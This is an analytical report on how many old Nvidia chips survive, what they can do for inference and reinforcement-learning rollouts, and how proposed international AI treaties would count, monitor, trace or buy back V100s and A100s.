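Barnett puts the size of the largest open models' parameters at around 1 TB, which matches a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. Holding that much takes at least 13 A100s with 80 GB, 25 A100s with 40 GB or 32 V100s with 32 GB. In practice, the owner would use whole eight-chip servers and leave room for the stored data about earlier tokens. Two such servers with 80 GB A100s have 1,280 GB of memory, which leaves about 280 GB free. The A100 and the V100 can store 8-bit parameters and expand them to 16 bits for the arithmetic.

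Suppose the 16 A100s write 256 texts at once, each about 8,000 tokens long, and the model stores 70 KB per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. The stored data then comes to 143 GB. Most large open models are sparse, but 256 different texts together use nearly all the parameters. At each step the chips must fetch both the parameters and the stored data:

(1,000 GB + 143 GB) ÷ (16 × 2,039 GB/s) = 0.035 seconds

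Each step adds one token to every text, so the upper limit is about 7,300 tokens per second. At a fifth of the limit, as in the *Splitwise* measurements, the output would be about 1,500 tokens per second. The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using maximum server power and excluding power for cooling.

| Chip | Chips per copy | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per second from 10,000 chips | kWh per million tokens |
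|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 32 GB | 40 | 1,600 | 400,000 | 3.0 |
| A100 40 GB | 32 | 2,200 | 700,000 | 3.2 |
| A100 80 GB | 16 | 1,500 | 910,000 | 2.5 |
| H100 | 16 | 2,400 | 1.5 million | 2.4 |
| B200 | 8 | 2,800 | 3.4 million | 1.4 |

These rates could be several times too high or too low. The one-fifth figure comes from running a much smaller model on a single server with 2023 software. Newer software should be faster, but spreading a model over several servers slows it down, especially on the V100s, which need five servers.

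Even so, 10,000 A100s could write about 79 billion tokens a day, enough to match the size of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8-trillion-token training set in about six months. They would write each text at only about six tokens per second, which is acceptable for synthetic data but slow for a customer waiting for a long answer.

### How developers divide their computing

Final training runs take up a small part of developers' computing budgets. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the estimated cost of the runs behind released models with total spending on research and development (R&D) computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest of the R&D budget went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

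The table also includes the cost of serving models, taken from Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and its spending breakdown for the other companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the final-run shares are based on twelve months of R&D spending, while the other columns cover nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai.

| Developer and period | R&D computing | Serving | Serving's share of the two | Final runs' share of R&D |
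|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | unknown |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 12.3% |

Final runs therefore account for about 7% of OpenAI's total computing costs, 12% of Z.ai's and 18% of MiniMax's. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and the split at any company may have changed since. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

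Old chips suit some of the remaining work better than the rest. Many experiments are small training runs, which need less networking than a large run but are still limited by how fast the chips do arithmetic. The supplement to AI 2027 forecasts that the leading developer will spend 35% of its computing on experiments in 2027 and 20% on synthetic data. If that is right, generating text for synthetic data will alone use more computing than final runs did at any of the three companies.

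Reinforcement learning also makes final training runs more suitable for older chips. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but have since shifted much of their effort to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so the gains came from later training.

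It is uncertain how much computing reinforcement learning takes, partly because it uses so little of chips' arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning. A FLOP count therefore understates the share of chip time spent on rollouts.

### Are old chips worth more as support?

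These measurements suggest that old chips are more useful alongside newer ones than in a training cluster of their own. Suppose a developer uses 6,000 H100s to generate rollouts. About 9,900 A100s with 80 GB have the same total memory bandwidth and could take over, freeing all 6,000 H100s for training. As a training cluster, the same A100s would match only 3,100 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or perhaps 1,600 to 2,100 if the H100s train in FP8. The A100s can therefore replace two to four times as many H100s when they generate rollouts, which also avoids the difficulty of keeping thousands of aging chips in sync.

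Electricity is less of an obstacle to using old chips for inference than for training. An A100 needs about twice as much energy as an H100 for the same 16-bit arithmetic, but in the calculation above it uses almost the same energy per token. At 8 cents per kWh, the electricity for a million tokens costs about 20 cents on A100s, 19 cents on H100s and 12 cents on B200s, excluding cooling.

Memory is a tighter limit, particularly as AI agents work on longer tasks. If each text in the trillion-parameter example grew from 8,000 tokens to 100,000, the free memory on 16 A100s would hold 40 texts instead of 256, and output would fall about sevenfold. Old chips are therefore best suited to short rollouts and short synthetic texts.

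The V100's outdated software is a drawback here too, and mixing chip types adds work. When Li and colleagues moved an unfinished text between different types of chip, the new chip had to process the whole text again before continuing it. The rollout experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

Old chips are useful in a supporting role only if their owner also has newer ones. The large American companies have so many newer chips that their old ones add little. Even measured by memory bandwidth, all the surviving V100s, A100s and A800s amount to only 4–5% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. China has more to gain, because its 275,000 surviving A100s and A800s are a larger share of its stock. If they are all 80 GB models, they equal about 167,000 H100s in memory bandwidth, compared with 87,000 in arithmetic speed.

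An owner with only old chips can't use them to free up a newer cluster, and would have to train models or run existing ones on them. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and warns that a model capable of automating AI research could speed up algorithmic progress through inference alone. If the chips' owner had a copy of such a model with a trillion parameters, 10,000 A100s could run 625 instances of it, each working on 256 texts at a time.

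## Treaty proposals: whether old chips would have to be counted

Whether an agreement has to count old chips depends mostly on how large a training run it allows. If it bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, fewer than 1,000 A100s are enough to break it. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, only the largest cloud companies and a few governments could gather enough old chips to exceed it. Published proposals set limits at both ends of that range.

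### The covered chip cluster rule

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. For models that exist when the agreement starts, it would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers have released the parameters of many such models, so the agreement could not stop people from using them, but it could limit how much anyone modifies them.

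At 40% utilization for 100 days, about 930 A100s reach 10^24 FLOP and about 93 reach 10^23.

To enforce these limits, the draft would require each country to place every covered chip cluster in a declared and monitored facility. A set of AI chips is a covered cluster if it has more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s (over 15,824 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or over 1,280 GB). Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, have links between servers faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. The definition does not exclude chips by launch date, so it includes V100s and A100s.

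Scher and colleagues chose 16 because few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, assuming FP8 precision and 50% utilization.

The original definition counted only speed. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the institute added the memory limit in April 2026 to make secret training across many small sites harder. A limit on speed alone undervalues old chips with large memories, and Rahman's May 2026 analysis recommends limiting memory as well.

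The table shows how many chips of each type it takes to exceed each limit. Exceeding either limit is enough, so the smaller number applies.

| Chip | Chips to exceed the speed limit | Chips to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| V100 16 GB | 127 | 81 |
| V100 32 GB | 127 | 41 |
| A100 40 GB | 51 | 33 |
| A100 80 GB | 51 | 17 |
| Google TPU v4 | 58 | 41 |
| AMD MI250X | 42 | 11 |
| H100 | 17 | 17 |
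| B200 | 8 | 8 |

The memory limit doesn't change how many H100s or B200s an owner could have without declaring them, but it lowers the number of 80 GB A100s by two-thirds. A university department with three eight-chip servers of these A100s would have to declare them. Under the speed limit alone, it could have six such servers without declaring any.

This also adds to the inspectors' work. Public records give no clue to who owns about 430,000 of the surviving A100s. If these chips were all in clusters just large enough to count, inspectors would have to find about 25,000 clusters under the memory limit, compared with 8,400 under the speed limit. The real number is probably much lower, because medium-sized cloud companies are likely to hold many of these chips in larger clusters.

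The draft agreement treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until its technical body certifies their destruction, so V100s in storage would count the same as V100s in use. Owners could not resell salvaged parts without permission.

Each country would have to list the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips in its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before any chips were moved.

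### Limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that only four set numerical limits. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The other four describe verification methods without specifying a limit.

Some limits apply to the total size of a training run, in FLOP, and others to the speed of the hardware, in FLOP/s. The table converts both into numbers of old chips. The FLOP rows assume a 100-day run at 40% utilization for A100s and 30% for V100s, and the FLOP/s rows use rated 16-bit speed.

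| Proposal | Limit | Consequence | A100s | V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring | 9 | 31 |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 930 | 3,100 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Ban | 9,300 | 31,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | License | 9,300 | 31,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Ban | 930,000 | 3.1 million |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | License | 320 | 800 |
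| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | License | 3,200 | 8,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 FLOP/s | Ban | 32,000 | 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban | 320,000 | 800,000 |

The proposed bans have thresholds that differ by a factor of 1,000, and so does the number of chips needed to reach them. A dozen countries have enough A100s with known owners for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Meta, the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy and the Chinese fund High-Flyer each have enough for a run of 10^25. A run of 10^27 would take almost two-thirds of the 1.45 million A100s and A800s that survive in the middle estimate, and more than the 820,000 in the low estimate.

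The same computation needs fewer chips if it is spread over more time. Completing 10^27 FLOP in a year takes about 254,000 A100s. China has an estimated 275,000 A100s and A800s, so its government could in principle complete such a run in 11 months, if it could take the chips from all their owners and make them work together.

The licensing limits on speed would affect many old clusters that are far from reaching the limits on total training compute. Sweden's Berzelius, with 752 A100s, would need a license under the 10^17 FLOP/s limit, although it would take more than three years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. The speed bans would affect no A100 cluster on record. Even the roughly 25,000 A100s that reportedly trained GPT-4 fall short of 10^19 FLOP/s.

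### Export-control thresholds

An agreement also has to define which chips it covers. For simplicity, Scher and Thiergart adopt the criteria in American export controls, but they note that officials had to revise those criteria because AI chips are hard to define. Nvidia, for example, designed the A800 to fall just outside the original rule.

The current rule controls the A100 but appears to exempt the V100. AMD's MI250X has a total processing performance of about 6,100, above the main threshold of 4,800. Google's TPU v4 is below that threshold at 4,400, so its status depends on its performance density.

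A treaty that copied these criteria would cover about 90% of the computing power in the old Nvidia fleet, because most of it is in A100s and A800s. Whether the excluded V100s matter depends on how much computation the treaty allows in a single run. All 370,000 surviving V100s together could complete only about an eighth of a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days. But the oil company Saudi Aramco has 7,912 of them, which could complete 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time, more than twice what the MIRI draft would allow.

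Export controls suit a treaty poorly because they apply to individual chips, while the size of a training run depends on how many chips work together. The MIRI draft instead adds up the capacity of a whole cluster. Scher and colleagues chose this approach because, they say, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

### The case for ignoring old chips

The surviving V100s, A100s and A800s provide about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power, and that share is falling as companies install newer chips. Finding them would take far more than 2.5% of the inspectors' effort, because many are in small clusters and their sales records are old. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring more computing power costs more and can intrude on privacy or expose military sites.

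They also describe a "performance effect". When training methods improve, everyone can train better models, but those with the most chips still train the best ones. If an agreement covers only the most capable models at any given time, watching the largest chip owners may be enough.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is also a precedent for leaving out what inspectors cannot easily find. It did not ban underground nuclear tests, because they were hard to detect.

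Another version of this position would control only new chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the countries that make the most advanced chips. These countries could require security features in the chips and keep an audited registry of them. They could also require that chips slow down or stop working without continuing approval. Nobody can build such features into a V100 sold in 2018, but under this approach the old chips would gradually wear out as the number of controlled chips grew.

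How soon that happens depends on how long chips last. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a lifetime of about three years would provide "inbuilt planned obsolescence", limiting the time attackers have to exploit a chip's weaknesses. Three years is too short for the A100, which Amazon and CoreWeave still rent out. The paper cites the study of the Titan supercomputer, but most of Titan's GPUs lasted longer than three years.

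Koopmanschap and Barten leave old chips out for a different reason. They argue that inspectors can keep monitored facilities under control even if the limit on computing falls, but one of their conditions is that the rules exclude "legacy and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security". They do not say which generations count as legacy. The exclusion simplifies their argument but is not evidence that the excluded chips are harmless.

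Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million chips may be unaccounted for. Their world total is based on Epoch AI data that begin in 2022, so it leaves out the roughly 1.28 million V100s and A100s that Nvidia shipped before then. Many of those no longer work, but the omission is still large compared with the number of chips they estimate could be hidden.

The strength of this position depends on the limit. At 10^27 FLOP, it works for nearly every owner. Meta's 16,000 A100s, for example, would take about 16 years to complete a run of that size. The exceptions are the biggest American cloud companies and the Chinese government, which inspectors would be watching anyway because of their newer chips.

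If the treaty limited training runs to 10^25 FLOP, Meta's cluster could reach the limit in only 58 days, so inspectors would have to count at least the largest old clusters. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, ignoring old chips would leave hundreds of thousands of A100s available for banned training. Old chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but they could still be used to exceed the limit, because it stays fixed as frontier AI advances.

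A scope that covers only large operations can have the same effect. Baker and colleagues analyze verification only for uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. A 10^25 FLOP run on A100s falls within that scope, but a 10^24 FLOP run can fall just outside it.

### The case for counting them

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones. They write that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not only from their share of the total. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, makes the same argument in a later paper.

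Even a small untracked share of the world's chips could provide a lot of computing power. If inspectors tracked 99% of a world stock equal to 20 million H100s, the untracked 1% would have the computing power of 200,000 H100s, or about 634,000 A100s. In 100 days, those chips could complete about 680 training runs of 10^24 FLOP or 68 runs of 10^25 FLOP, but only about two-thirds of a 10^27 FLOP run. A stock of this size becomes more dangerous as better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a given model.

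Distrust between governments is another reason to count old chips. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they don't think voluntary declarations would be enough. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military data centers. If the agreement exempted old chips, neither side could resolve such suspicions about them.

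#### Weak security features

Old chips are also harder to monitor from a distance. Scher and Thiergart describe how a future chip could prove its location by responding to servers around the world, which would time each response. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, so it would have to protect that key even from its owner. Nvidia did not design the V100 or A100 to do this. The H100 was the first Nvidia chip with confidential computing, which protects a running program and its data from the machine's operator.

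Software updates could add some tracking to existing chips, but owners could refuse to install them. Scher and colleagues also doubt that current chips' security would withstand an attack by a government. For now, inspectors would need to count the chips in person and install cameras.

Inspectors could later attach monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues discuss sensors that measure chips' power use and equipment that records the data passing between chips. Some versions could work with existing hardware, though the strongest would require changes to the equipment around the chips. Scher and Thiergart think one type of secure add-on processor could be designed and tested in under two years. According to the MIRI draft, fitting such devices to old chips might take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Retrofitting would still require an inventory, because inspectors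 have to find a chip before they can fit a device to it.

If monitoring fails, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort for any facility. Shutting down old chips would remove only a small part of the world's computing power, but it could be a serious loss for a university with nothing newer.

#### How complete a count would have to be

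The argument from absolute numbers sets no limit on which chips should be counted. Enough gaming cards could also add up to a large computer, and few people want inspectors to register those. The MIRI draft leaves clusters below its limit unregistered. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as guesses, and they set that limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

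The argument supports counting only the largest holdings if the threshold is 10^27 FLOP, but a nearly complete count if it is 10^24. A 10^24 FLOP run needs 930 A100s, or 0.06% of those surviving in the middle estimate, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of surviving A100s to rule out a single run from the count alone. No inventory of chips this old is likely to be that accurate, so a strict agreement would also have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

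### Counting in stages

A third position is that governments can count old chips if they start with the largest clusters. An appendix to the MIRI draft sets out a timetable for doing this. The next table converts the size threshold at each stage into a number of old chips, based on their 16-bit speed. The last column shows how much training could be done in 100 days on the largest A100 cluster still unregistered after each stage.

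| Deadline | Clusters registered (H100-equivalents) | In A100s | In V100s | Largest unregistered cluster, FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | over 10,000 | 31,700 | 79,100 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Day 10 | over 1,000 | 3,170 | 7,910 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Day 100 | over 100 | 317 | 791 | 3.4 × 10^23 |
| Year 2 | over 16 | 51 | 127 | 5.5 × 10^22 |

Inspectors would need to go further down the list if the agreement set a lower limit. For a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the first stage would be enough to cover any single site. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would also need the second stage, and a ban at 10^24 FLOP would need the third. The fourth stage guards against longer runs and against owners who combine several small sites. The memory limit makes that stage stricter for 80 GB A100s than the table shows.

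No publicly known A100 cluster is large enough on its own to be registered on the first day. Meta's 16,000 A100s equal about 5,000 H100s and Leonardo's 13,824 equal about 4,400, so both would be registered in the second stage. Berzelius and the Delta cluster in Illinois would be registered in the third. But chips at the same site count together, so governments would register a large cloud data center's A100s on the first day, along with its newer chips.

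Under this timetable, a group of A100s just below the first cut-off could complete 10^24 FLOP in about three days, a week before its registration deadline. The danger is limited because owners would have to report all covered clusters from the first day, and governments would probably already know about most clusters of that size.

Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would also have to move into a smaller number of secure facilities. Their owners could keep the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

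#### How far back sales records go

Besides declarations, sales records are the main tool for finding medium-sized clusters. The MIRI draft proposes collecting them from chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors for the "previous few years". That would work well for H100s and Blackwell chips, but much less well for older chips.

For an agreement that started at the end of 2026, three years of records would cover no V100s and almost no A100s, because A100 shipments ended in 2023. Five years would cover about 1.02 million A100s and A800s, or 61% of those shipped, but still no V100s. Seven years would cover all the A100s and roughly a quarter of the V100s. The records would have to go back to 2017 to include every V100. An agreement meant to count old chips should therefore call for records by chip model, without a time limit.

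Complete records would remove most of the uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold, but would not show what happened to them afterward. In the middle estimate, about 250,000 V100s and 230,000 A100s and A800s have broken or been scrapped. Their owners cannot produce destruction certificates because the organization that would issue them did not exist at the time. Even if every owner were honest, inspectors comparing sales with declarations would find about 480,000 chips missing.

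Part of that gap could be a hidden stock. If only 1% of the missing A100s and A800s still worked and were in one place, they could complete about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors would need other evidence of disposal, such as recyclers' invoices or warranty returns, and would have to accept that some owners never kept any. The gap grows with each year of delay, because owners continue to scrap chips without certificates.

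#### Buy-back and certified destruction

Buying old chips may be more effective than tracing them. Under the MIRI draft, governments could buy old chips or offer benefits, such as cheap electricity, to owners who move them into monitored facilities. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price to prevent anyone from repairing them for secret use. Scher and colleagues rate such programs as very useful for finding domestic clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, but sales records as only somewhat useful. They are less optimistic about buy-backs as a check on other countries, presumably because a government hiding chips would not sell them.

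Universities and small companies may care more about access to computing than about owning the hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering small owners tax incentives to move their chips into large data centers, or cheap access to public computing facilities so that they don't need their own chips. An owner of V100s could gain from such an exchange, since a few newer chips would do the same work with less electricity.

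The cost would be modest by the AI industry's standards. If governments paid $1,000 for each of the 370,000 surviving V100s and $5,000 for each of the 430,000 A100s without a traceable owner, they would spend about $2.5 billion, slightly less than the price of 100,000 H100s in 2023. These prices are assumptions, and a company that still rents out its A100s would want more.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for destroying older equipment under supervision. It listed by name the warships each country had to scrap. Chips are much harder to list than battleships, but nobody is building more V100s or A100s. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors can track all new production, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. Each old chip they then find and destroy permanently reduces the number left to count.
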